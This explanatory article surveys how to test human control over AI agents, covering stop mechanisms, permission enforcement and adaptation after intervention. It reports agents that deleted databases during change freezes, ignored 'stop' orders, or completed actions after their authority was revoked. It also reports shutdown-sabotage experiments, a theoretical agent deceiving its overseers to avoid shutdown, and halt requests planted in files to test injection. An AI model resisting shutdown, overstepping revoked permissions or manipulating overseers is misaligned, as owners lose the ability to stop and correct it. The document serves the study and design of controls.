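# Evaluating Human Control over AI Agents: Enforcement and Adaptation after Intervention

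## What human control over an agent consists of

Human control over an AI agent is the ability of a person or an organisation to stop, restrict or redirect the agent while it works. The subject became pressing when companies began to sell AI systems that can write and run code, operate a browser, send e-mail and pay with a stored card. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may already have deleted a database by the time someone notices its mistake.

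*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI systems of varying autonomy. In 81 of them, people could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the system. In one, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. The counts cover only reported incidents, so they do not measure how often systems fail.

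A test of control can cover whether an intervention took effect, what the agent did next, how good the result was and what resources it took. Most tests cover only one of these.

### Agents, harnesses and owners

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a shell (a command line for operating a computer) or an e-mail account. By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the loop that turns the model into an agent. Software gives the model a prompt, carries out the action that the model's output requests, returns the result and calls the model again. This software is called the harness. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for example, is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it, according to Anthropic documentation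 cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026).

The distinction matters because a limit's strength depends on where it is placed. An owner can write "ask before you send" into the standing instructions that the model reads. Gertler and colleagues point out that such guidance is not enforced, because it works only by influencing the model's output. The harness can contain a permission model, which sorts actions into those the agent may take freely, those that need approval and those it may never take. It can also run the agent in a sandbox, a technical boundary that limits which files, programs and network connections the agent can reach. Permissions and sandboxes can fail independently. An agent in an intact sandbox can still destroy the wrong file inside its own workspace, and an approval rule cannot contain a process that has escaped the sandbox.

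A test result therefore describes a model and its harness together. Gertler and colleagues note that the same model solved 2% of a set of 50 programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. The harness can have a larger effect on safety. After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a production harness and system prompt could cut the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold on a single evaluation.

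The owner is the person or organisation that the agent works for, and that pays for its work and bears the consequences of its mistakes. When a shop uses an agent to answer complaints, the shop is the owner, even if an employee started the run and another company trained the model.

### Four kinds of intervention

An intervention occurs when a person, or a rule set by a person, stops, denies, restricts or redirects an agent. A stop ends the run. A denial refuses one action, such as a particular refund, and changes nothing else. A standing restriction rules out a class of actions from then on, so it must still apply a hundred steps later. A redirection changes the agent's goal or method, for example by having it handle billing complaints before delivery complaints.

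After a stop, the agent should do nothing more. A denial, a restriction or a redirection usually leaves work that the owner wants done.

Other papers classify human control differently. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. Their definition includes reversal, which concerns effects that already exist, whereas the four kinds above concern what the agent does next. They also recommend a graduated response, from slowing the agent down, through pausing and isolating it, to shutting it off. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) divides control more finely, into six kinds of interruption at seven points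 in the agent's loop, on the grounds that "allow" and "deny" are too coarse.

Controls between a full stop and no action at all are useful in practice. Because an emergency stop is expensive, people tend to avoid it and let a faulty process run, as Herrmann (2026) observes in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. When the only switch is a crude one, they may also forget to turn the system back on, as some lorry drivers do after disabling a brake assistant that reacts to cars joining the motorway. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from their incidents that users need controls between delegating everything and doing everything by hand.

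### A change of permission halfway through a task

Suppose an agent is answering customer complaints by e-mail. It reads each complaint, looks up the order, writes a reply and sends it. Halfway through the complaints, the owner sees that some replies promise too much, withdraws permission to send and asks for drafts instead. This combines a standing restriction (no sending) with a redirection (writing drafts).

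The owner's decision has to reach both the harness, so that it can block a send, and the model, so that it can change its plan. If the owner only changes a setting, the model may get no sign of the new rule until a send fails. The model may comply with a typed message alone, but nothing enforces it.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows how much it matters to tell an agent that its authority has changed. Five models worked on tasks during which the owner withdrew an approval or changed a fact it depended on. In one arm, no technical control blocked the action that was no longer authorized. Without any signal of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a plain factual notice, those numbers fell to one and zero. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, still completed 15 runs without authority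 in the notice condition, but in 12 of them it had issued the action together with its preparation, before a notice could arrive.

Messages can also get lost. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In a post reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, she explained that her large inbox had triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses earlier conversation to fit the model's limited input, and that the instruction was lost. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. Yue sent several messages, including "Stop don't do anything", but the agent kept issuing commands. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), she had to intervene physically. She had given both her original limit and her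 orders to stop through the conversation.

Enforcement means that the intervention limits what the agent can bring about, whatever it tries. For the complaints agent, something outside the model must block any attempt to send an e-mail. The obvious way to do this is through the permission the owner granted to the agent's software, but e-mail services do not always separate permission to draft from permission to send. Google lists a Gmail permission that covers both managing drafts and sending. The documentation of Nylas, a company that sells software for connecting to e-mail accounts, shows that the permission needed to write drafts is also enough to send. The owner therefore has to enforce a "drafts only" rule elsewhere, for example in the harness, which can pass on a request to save a draft and refuse a request to send.

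*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not prove an action is still authorised, because the owner may have revoked the grant behind it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes what can remain in progress when the owner withdraws permission. A reply may be waiting in a queue, or a second agent may hold access that the first one passed on. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking authority in the same indivisible step that produces the effect. In the example, the mail service would check the permission as it releases each message, so the owner could not withdraw permission between the check and the dispatch.

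The agent may then write drafts for the remaining complaints, retry the failed send, look for another route to the customer, ask the owner what to do, or give up. The owner may end up with a folder of usable drafts and a list of the replies already sent, or with an unexplained error. The burden on the owner includes model charges, delay, any lost work and repairs, and the attention people must give to all this.

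### Four possible outcomes

We can classify these endings by whether the limit held and how well the agent adapted afterward (post-intervention adaptation). The limit held if a send after the withdrawal could not take effect. The agent adapted well if it respected the limit and produced a good result with a reasonable use of resources.

| | The agent adapted well | The agent adapted badly |
|---|---|---|
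| **The limit held** | No reply can leave. The owner receives good drafts for the remaining complaints. | No reply can leave. The agent keeps retrying, or gives up although it could have written drafts. |
| **The limit did not hold** | The agent switches to drafts, but a send would have gone through, or a queued reply slips out. | The agent goes on sending, or finds another way to reach customers, and succeeds. |

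The lower left cell is the least intuitive. An out-of-scope attempt is an action aimed at something the owner has not permitted, such as trying to send after the withdrawal. The boundary yield is the probability that such an attempt takes effect because nothing blocks it. It can be 100% even when an obedient agent makes no such attempt.

A test of enforcement alone gives the same score to both cells in the upper row. In Santos-Grueiro's experiment, no unauthorised effect occurred on the path with an enforced check with any of the five models, as the design guaranteed. For each model, 42 of the 108 runs with a change still left a permitted way to finish. Qwen found it in 9 of those runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 30, so the owner would have received more than three times as much finished work from GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the two models had identical enforcement scores.

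A test of adaptation alone cannot distinguish between the two cells in the left column. GPT-5.6 Sol had only one unauthorised completion in 36 runs with a notice, which looks almost perfect. But nothing enforced the limit, and there were 25 unauthorised completions when the notice did not arrive.

Ordinary task scores can leave both questions unanswered. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew it just before the agent's first change to the customer's account. Four of the models made the change without permission in all three of their unprotected runs. The official scorer, which compares only the final state of the database, gave all twelve runs full credit.

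Even a test of adaptation can mislead if it includes only one kind of correct ending. In some cases the agent should stop safely, which means reporting that it cannot go on within its limits and taking no further action. This was the right ending in the other 66 of Santos-Grueiro's 108 runs. In other cases the agent should recover by completing the permitted part of the task after a refusal. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) uses analytical tasks that an agent should continue if a prerequisite is met and stop if it is not. When the instructions made clear that a justified stop counted as completion, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct stops rose from 23% to 79%, but its rate of correct continuations fell from 82% to 67%. A test with only cases that call for a stop would have recorded the large improvement and missed the decline.

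### Oversight and control

Regulations and standards often blur the difference between watching an agent and being able to act on it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight by time and purpose. Control is operational, takes place before or during a run, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against future ones. The paper uses an older definition of control from management research, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". For example, a shop owner exercises oversight by reading the agent's sent folder each evening, and control by blocking its next message.

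Oversight can prevent harm only if it triggers a control, as Manheim and Homewood note, and people can hardly use a control well if they cannot see when it is needed. Even with both, people may not be able to intervene in time. Wang and colleagues record a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, too fast for anyone to notice and react. People may also stop checking what they approve. Bengio and colleagues describe this as approval fatigue, which sets in when people see many confirmation requests, and someone who comes to approve every e-mail unread is not really exercising their power to intervene.

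Because control includes measures taken before a run, Manheim and Homewood count a model's training and system prompt as forms of control. This is a broad reading, since it groups a trained habit of obedience with a gate that no output of the model can open.

### Controllability

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, give the definition closest to what a test would need. A controllable system can be reliably interrupted, overridden, redirected and constrained through explicit signals as it runs, "while preserving ordinary utility when such signals are absent". The utility requirement excludes agents that are easy to stop only because they never do anything.

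But usefulness is protected only while nobody is intervening. In the e-mail example, that covers the replies before the owner's change of mind but not the drafts afterwards. Li and colleagues require five properties of a controllable system: authority, interruptibility, runtime enforceability, persistence and auditability. None of these includes the quality of the work that follows an intervention. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a poor control layer can block too much and make a system less useful, but their benchmark, ControlBench, scores only whether the agent fails to yield.

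Other definitions are broader. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) calls for transfers of control to cause minimal interruption and for their cost to be estimated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to setting and achieving goals, so an owner whose limit held but who received no usable drafts would also have lost some control. Removing the clause about absent signals from Li and colleagues' definition makes it broad enough for both questions. Controllability is then the degree to which people can stop, override, redirect and restrict a deployed agent while it remains useful, including after they have intervened.

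There are four competing views of what tests of control should measure. The first is that control must be enforced from outside the agent, the second that it depends on the agent's willingness to yield, the third that it must allow useful work without too great a burden, and the fourth that it belongs to people and organisations. Supporters of these views disagree about whether an absence of violations shows that enforcement worked, how to tell good adaptation from evasion, and whether a test isolates the effect of the intervention.

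## The view that control must be enforced from outside the agent

Typing "stop" adds a line of text to the model's input. The agent may then halt, or it may carry on, as Summer Yue's e-mail agent did. Supporters of outside enforcement argue that an owner who relies on the agent to halt does not yet have control. In their view, a stop has to work whatever the model outputs, so it has to be built into software or hardware that the agent cannot change.

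Perez (2026), a legal scholar, makes the fullest argument for this view in *The Law of Stop*. The argument builds on the separation between the model and the program that runs it. A model's output resisting shutdown has no effect unless the program carries it out. Because the program is conventional software, revoking its credentials, closing its account or cutting its connection will halt it. A prompt gives no such guarantee. "However firmly phrased, an instruction is only another consideration the model weighs," Perez writes, citing experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown that they had been told to allow.

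The argument also applies to agents that are not hostile but obey too easily. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez would therefore have a mechanism outside the agent, rather than the agent itself, verify who is giving an order and whether that person is allowed to give it.

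Enforcement from outside the agent is also easier to test. A model's obedience can change with a new version, a longer conversation or a reworded prompt, so testers have to test it again after each change. A rule in the harness that blocks every request to send e-mail works the same way with any model.

But a rule blocks only the actions that someone thought to forbid. Perez acknowledges that an agent can cross a limit through a series of small steps, none of which would justify stopping it. Catching this requires monitoring the whole sequence as well as checking each action.

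### A legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop

Perez identifies six points at which an agent can be halted. He proposes that the law require whoever controls one of these points to maintain the ability to halt the agent there, and to do so when ordered. At each point, a halt leaves something running or unrepaired.

| Where the halt applies | What stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions already issued |
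| Interfaces to tools and services | Use of the blocked tool | Work through other tools |
| The server running the agent's program | The program on that server | The model, and any copy of the program started elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Answers to the program's requests | The program, and tool calls already issued |
| The processors beneath the model | The model's computation | The program on its own server |
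| The power supply | The local equipment | Effects elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs |

Different firms usually control these points. The shop with the complaints agent can cut off its e-mail tool, but only the model's provider can stop the model from answering. Perez therefore also wants every party needed to stop an agent to agree to a binding interruption plan before deployment.

Existing law falls well short of this. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and corporate policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to systems in operation. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, but gives no public authority the power to trigger that interruption.

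Perez supports the proposal with 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which two language models coded independently. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, incidents with agentic systems mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them, while in cases of informational or economic harm, usually no one had clear authority to intervene. The 80% probably overstates how often stops fail, because a stop that prevents all harm is unlikely to produce an incident report. The finding about agents is more relevant to the proposed duty, since legal authority to stop a system is of little use without the technical means to do it.

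### How outside enforcement works

**Permission checks.** Before running any action the model requests, the harness checks it against the current permissions. If the owner of the complaints agent has withdrawn permission to send, the harness returns an error that explains the refusal. The harness must look up the permission at every call, because a copy saved at the start of the run would still allow sending.

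**Spending and step limits.** In late 2025, two agents in a research system got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with this case and proposes giving each agent budgets for tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), tool calls, rounds of work, time and money. The run ends when the agent exhausts any of them.

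Ye and Tan distinguish soft limits from hard ones. With a soft limit, the prompt includes the remaining budget, which the agent may use to plan or may ignore. With a hard limit, a monitor outside the agent adds up consumption after each action and halts the run when the total reaches the threshold.

An agent can exceed even a hard token limit, because the total for a model call is available only after the call ends. The monitor can prevent the next call but cannot keep the current one within budget. If the budget is *b* and the largest possible call uses *m* tokens, an agent that makes one call at a time can use almost *b* + *m*. With *k* calls in parallel on a shared budget, the bound rises to *b* + *km*. The owner can reduce *m* by capping the length of each answer. Limits on rounds and tool calls do not have this problem, since the harness can count each one before allowing it.

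In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. The trial was part of an experiment with 50 research tasks, for which Ye and Tan report no violations of their rule that the budgets a parent agent gives its sub-agents must not add up to more than its own. An agent can overrun its share without violating this rule, because the rule only limits how the parent divides its budget.

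An owner can cut off an agent's access to other services by revoking the passwords or digital keys its program needs to use them. If the owner revokes the key at the mail service, that service refuses the agent's requests even when the harness is faulty or a forgotten copy of the agent is still running. Owners can also issue keys that expire unless someone renews them, so that access ends by default. Perez describes proposals to apply the same principle to AI chips, which would stop working without periodic authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator.

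**Termination.** Ending the main process may leave sub-agents, scheduled tasks and queued messages behind, so a full stop has to find and end everything the run started. The order of these steps can also matter. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where abruptly losing power can cause the release that the operators want to prevent. For an agent, a sensible order would be to refuse new actions, cancel pending ones, and then end the processes, with the logs already stored where the agent cannot alter them.

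### Four human controls in a chemistry laboratory

A chemistry laboratory has put much of this into practice. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose and submit measurements on a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. The agent was comparing ways to make an organic dye across 28 small wells on a plate.

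The researchers had four separate controls:

- **Campaign approval.** A person approves the objective, the method, the wells, the injection volume and the maximum number of injections before the campaign begins.
- **Execution switch.** A person can withdraw the agent's permission to act, with effect before its next action that would change anything.
- **Stop.** This cancels the agent's current turn. An injection already under way finishes, and the system records it.
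- **Emergency stop.** This withdraws permission to act, refuses new submissions and keeps the campaign from waking the agent until a person releases it. It also leaves a running injection alone.

The agent never commands the instrument directly. Software on the laboratory's server first checks each request against the emergency stop, the execution switch and the approved limits. A second layer confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the right project. A service on the instrument's own computer then checks the method, the queue and whether anyone else is using the machine.

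These checks refused or deferred 12 requests during 465 tool calls. One refusal directly enforced a human decision by blocking an injection that the agent tried to submit before the researcher had switched execution on. The agent then posted the request in the shared project room for the researcher to review. The other 11 cases involved duplicate requests, a full queue and conflicts over the instrument. The 12 cases show that the software checks worked in ordinary operation, but they provide little evidence about a person's ability to halt the agent, because nobody used Stop or the emergency stop during the physical campaign.

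The campaign also exposed a weakness in how the system handled human changes to the limit. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher wanted to raise it to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. The agent stayed within the limit throughout, but the limit was less well protected than the design suggested.

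### What a test of the mechanism should measure

**Stop time** is the time from the owner's order to the last effect of the run. Starting at the order includes any delay before it reaches the control system, and ending at the last effect includes tools that keep working after the model has stopped. In the laboratory, an injection that began just before an emergency stop would run to its end, which would take about 15 minutes on the figure that Liu and colleagues used in their simulations. The instrument's queue holds 20 runs, or about five hours of work, so a test would need to check whether an emergency stop also holds back queued runs. Testers should give the order at different moments, such as during a model call, during a tool call and with a full queue, and report the slowest result as well as the average.

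**Coverage** is the share of everything the run started that the stop ends. To measure it, the tester sets up a known collection of sub-agents, background jobs, scheduled tasks and queued messages, gives the stop order, and counts what is still active, including any credentials that still work. The result should name each item that remains active rather than give only a percentage, because a stop that ends 99 out of 100 processes has failed if the remaining one can make payments.

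**Persistence** is whether the intervention still holds after a restart. The laboratory agent rereads its saved records at every turn, so its campaign can continue after the software restarts. A stop must therefore be saved at least as reliably as the campaign. The tester should restart the harness, the host machine and the control service in turn, and check that nothing resumes until an authorized person releases it. A standing restriction must also apply to sub-agents that the agent creates later.

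The remaining measure is **behaviour when the control service fails**. If the service that checks permissions goes down, the system can either refuse all requests ("fail closed") or let them through ("fail open"). The tester should switch off the service mid-run and check whether the agent can still act. Failing closed is safer after a stop, but it interrupts legitimate work during every outage, so the test should also record how much work it delays.

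### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, says that a central system can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. This interval is part of the stop time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, which tracks the company's research workloads, including agents that run during training and evaluation.

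A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains the mechanism. A monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay occurs because this software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and aims for an immediate stop.

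The figure is an upper limit on one stage of stopping OpenAI's research jobs. It leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, as well as tool calls that the agent had already issued, which can continue after the model stops answering. It does not apply to OpenAI's public products, which have separate procedures for taking a model out of service.

If OpenAI's control service, Control Room, breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system is designed to refuse requests for model output until service returns. According to 凤凰网, this protection covers all research work on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

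A halt that takes thirty-five seconds is fast for a person but slow compared with how quickly an agent can act. It can limit a long-running problem, but only a check before the action can prevent something like the nine-second database deletion that Wang and colleagues recorded.

### The problem of half-finished work

A mechanism can pass all these tests and still leave a task half finished. Suppose the owner stops the complaints agent after it has issued a refund but before it has recorded the payment or told the customer. The agent does nothing further, as the owner wished, but someone now has to work out which customers have received their money.

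Limits can also leave the owner with less finished work. Ye and Tan tested agents on 70 programming problems with and without a contract. The agents under contract used 90% fewer tokens and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for the agents without one. That difference was not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the hard limit, because the agents under contract saw their remaining budget and had at most three rounds of work instead of six.

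Supporters of outside enforcement can reply that this is a separate engineering problem with its own solutions. Software can group a refund and its record into one transaction, so that both take effect or neither does. It can also save checkpoints from which another agent or a person can continue. Perez suggests delaying when some actions become final. For example, a bank could hold a transfer before settlement, and a deleted file could stay recoverable for a time. None of these measures needs the agent's cooperation. Treating the two problems separately also makes test results easier to interpret, because a weak model's poor drafts do not count against a sound mechanism.

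The reply is convincing for a full stop, after which the agent has nothing left to do. It is weaker for a denial or a restriction, because the owner still wants the agent to write the remaining drafts, which a checkpoint cannot do. Even a full stop does not separate the two problems completely. The EU's AI Act requires that a system halt "in a safe state" but does not define one, and Perez points out that whether an agent has reached such a state depends on where the halt took effect and what was preserved. A test of the mechanism should therefore at least record which actions were complete, pending or half done when the agent stopped.

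## The view that control depends on the agent's willingness to yield

A rule in the harness can stop the complaints agent from sending e-mail, but it cannot make the agent write a good draft instead. Redirecting an agent requires its cooperation. Some researchers conclude that control depends on whether the agent is willing to yield, that is, to accept a correction and act on it.

The main argument for this view is that no mechanism covers every route to an effect. A shop that blocks its agent's e-mail tool may have left open a notes field that customers can read on their order page. A more capable agent with more tools has more such routes, and people will have listed fewer of them in advance. An agent that accepts the owner's decision leaves the unlisted routes alone. Willingness to yield also covers limits that software can hardly check, such as "stop promising too much". These points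 suggest that outside enforcement is not enough, though they don't make it unnecessary.

### Corrigibility

This willingness is called corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must preserve people's ability to correct it and any new agents it creates.

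In theory, an agent that maximises some quantity can usually get more of it by continuing to run, so it has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties can fix this, because a penalty for deception gives the agent a reason to search for ways of influencing people that the penalty does not cover. They compare adding such a penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil. They aim to avoid building "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot".

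Rewarding an agent for shutting down does not necessarily remove its incentive to prevent shutdown. In the simplest model, the agent receives the value of its task if nobody presses a shutdown button, and a fixed reward *c* for shutting down if someone does. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can deceive them, which reduces the task's value to 9 and the probability to 0.1. The expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* for honest behaviour and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* for deception, so the agent does better by deceiving them whenever *c* is below 7.75.

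A large reward creates the reverse problem. If the agent can give up 1 to alarm the programmers, so that they press the button with probability 0.9, it gains by doing so whenever *c* is above 10.25. The less the agent has to give up to manipulate them, the closer both thresholds move to 10. Soares and colleagues therefore set *c* equal to the most the agent could obtain without a press, which makes the agent indifferent to the button. This works in the simple model, but they knew of no design that met all their requirements, including that any new agents also obey shutdown commands.

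In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to a later theorem of this kind by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, but a request to stop changes the situation because it is evidence that continuing may do harm. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The objection assumes that the agent gives weight to what people want, which is an empirical question for any particular agent.

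### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn from interventions to avoid them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to switch it off and carry it in. The robot loses reward each time this happens, so it has an incentive to stay inside, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

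The proposed solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour and has the agent learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already do this. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so a forced stop does not lower the estimate. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that actually follows, even if it was forced, so it needs a small modification. The proof requires that interruptions at first succeed only some of the time, because an agent that people always interrupt in the same situation may never explore enough to learn the task.

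This result applies to agents that learn while people interrupt them. It does not show how a language model will respond when a request to stop appears in its input halfway through a task.

### The shutdown experiments of 2025

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on that question. According to Thorstad, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

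In these runs, the researchers did not instruct the models to allow the shutdown. When they did, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% after the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that ambiguous instructions explained much of the result. The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, and these instructions conflicted. When the instructions gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested, even when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad adds that the original study used a single harmless task, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model.

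The reply greatly weakens the experiments as evidence of a drive to survive, but it is less reassuring for owners. Someone who sees an agent making a mistake will type "stop" without saying whether that order overrides earlier instructions. If an agent yields only to careful wording, a test that uses such wording will overstate the owner's control.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) found this problem in agents carrying out a routine system check. None of 40 agents running on two OpenAI models stopped when a halt request arrived mid-task. They ran about 2.5 further commands on average, which was nearly all the remaining work. When the halt came as a prompt, the agents always acknowledged it, but typically only after finishing the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in the same set-up, so the failure depends on the model.

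### ShutdownMod

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) run a larger test that doesn't require a new scenario for each experiment. They cut off the record of an agent's work at some point and insert a request to stop, then give the shortened record to the model under test and score its response. The software blocks any task command in the response, so the work never continues.

The records came from 50 tasks or sessions in each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). Each of seven models received six versions of the request at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 evaluations. The versions were a plain order to stop, an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the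 token budget was nearly used up.

A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or check the request's signature. For the check, the instructions included a short code identifying the trusted operator's cryptographic key. If the model asked for a check, software outside the agent checked the signature and returned the result, and the model then had to decide how to respond. Postponing, refusing and issuing further task commands counted as non-compliance. Empty and garbled replies formed a separate category.

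Non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, with large differences between models:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
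| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The collections used different interfaces and scoring rules, so the columns do not show the effect of the type of task alone.

Compliance also varied with the wording of the request, which averages don't show. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain orders to stop but only 1.0% of task cancellations. On SWE-bench, the budget warning caused the most non-compliance, apparently because some models took it as a reason to hurry. Kimi responded to one such warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

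In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses with a labelled reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, probably by mistake. Other responses were harder to excuse, since 60.8% of all non-compliant SWE-chat responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. That figure is high partly because the models checked most requests. The paper's rates imply that models failed to comply about 1.1% of the time after a successful check and 2.0% of the time without one.

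In a smaller test, 19 models received only the plain order, with no signature check, and 15 of them failed to comply 10% of the time or less. But willingness to stop can differ greatly even between models from the same company, as Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44% of cases and its Opus 5 in none.

### What the signature check changed

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the six requests as plain text, with no trusted operator and no way to check a signature. They report much more non-compliance in those runs than in the main runs, with Qwen at 47.5% on Terminal-Bench and Fable 5 at 23.0%. But the earlier runs counted every reply that neither stopped, postponed nor refused as non-compliance, while the main runs counted such a reply only if it contained task commands.

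The share of replies that did not register a stop gives a fairer comparison. The table shows this share for Terminal-Bench, together with results from a separate test described below.

| Model | No stop, with signature check | No stop, without check | Stopped for a planted request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
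| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more often when the check was available. DeepSeek stopped much less often, mainly because a fifth of its replies contained neither a decision nor any work.

The check may not explain the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol verified only 7% of the Terminal-Bench requests but stopped for nearly all of them. Each request in these runs was also labeled a signed operator directive, and that label may have been enough to make the model stop. If so, the model might also obey a forged request with the same label.

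### Stopping for the wrong person

An agent that stops for anyone is also a problem, because an outsider can halt the owner's work. Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's emergency halt request in files and database results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. Here the correct response was to ignore it and keep working.

The models that stopped most readily for the owner also tended to stop for these planted requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, while Qwen, which complied least with genuine requests, stopped for none. Biyani and colleagues conclude that an agent that cannot verify the sender must risk either ignoring a genuine request or obeying a planted one. A model that any stranger can stop would therefore score well on a test that measures only obedience.

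The trade-off is weaker than this suggests. The rates for genuine requests cover six versions of the request, but the planted requests used only one, the overseer's halt. On that version alone, five models stopped for every genuine request on Terminal-Bench, but they stopped for between 5 and 26 of the 32 planted ones. Fable 5 stopped for 96% of the genuine requests and only one of the planted ones. Some models can evidently use a request's location as a clue to its authority, even without a signature.

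These differences are imprecise because there were only 32 planted requests per model. The experiment also included no planted requests while the signature check was available, so it does not show that verification prevents a stranger from stopping an agent.

### Whether the tests look like tests

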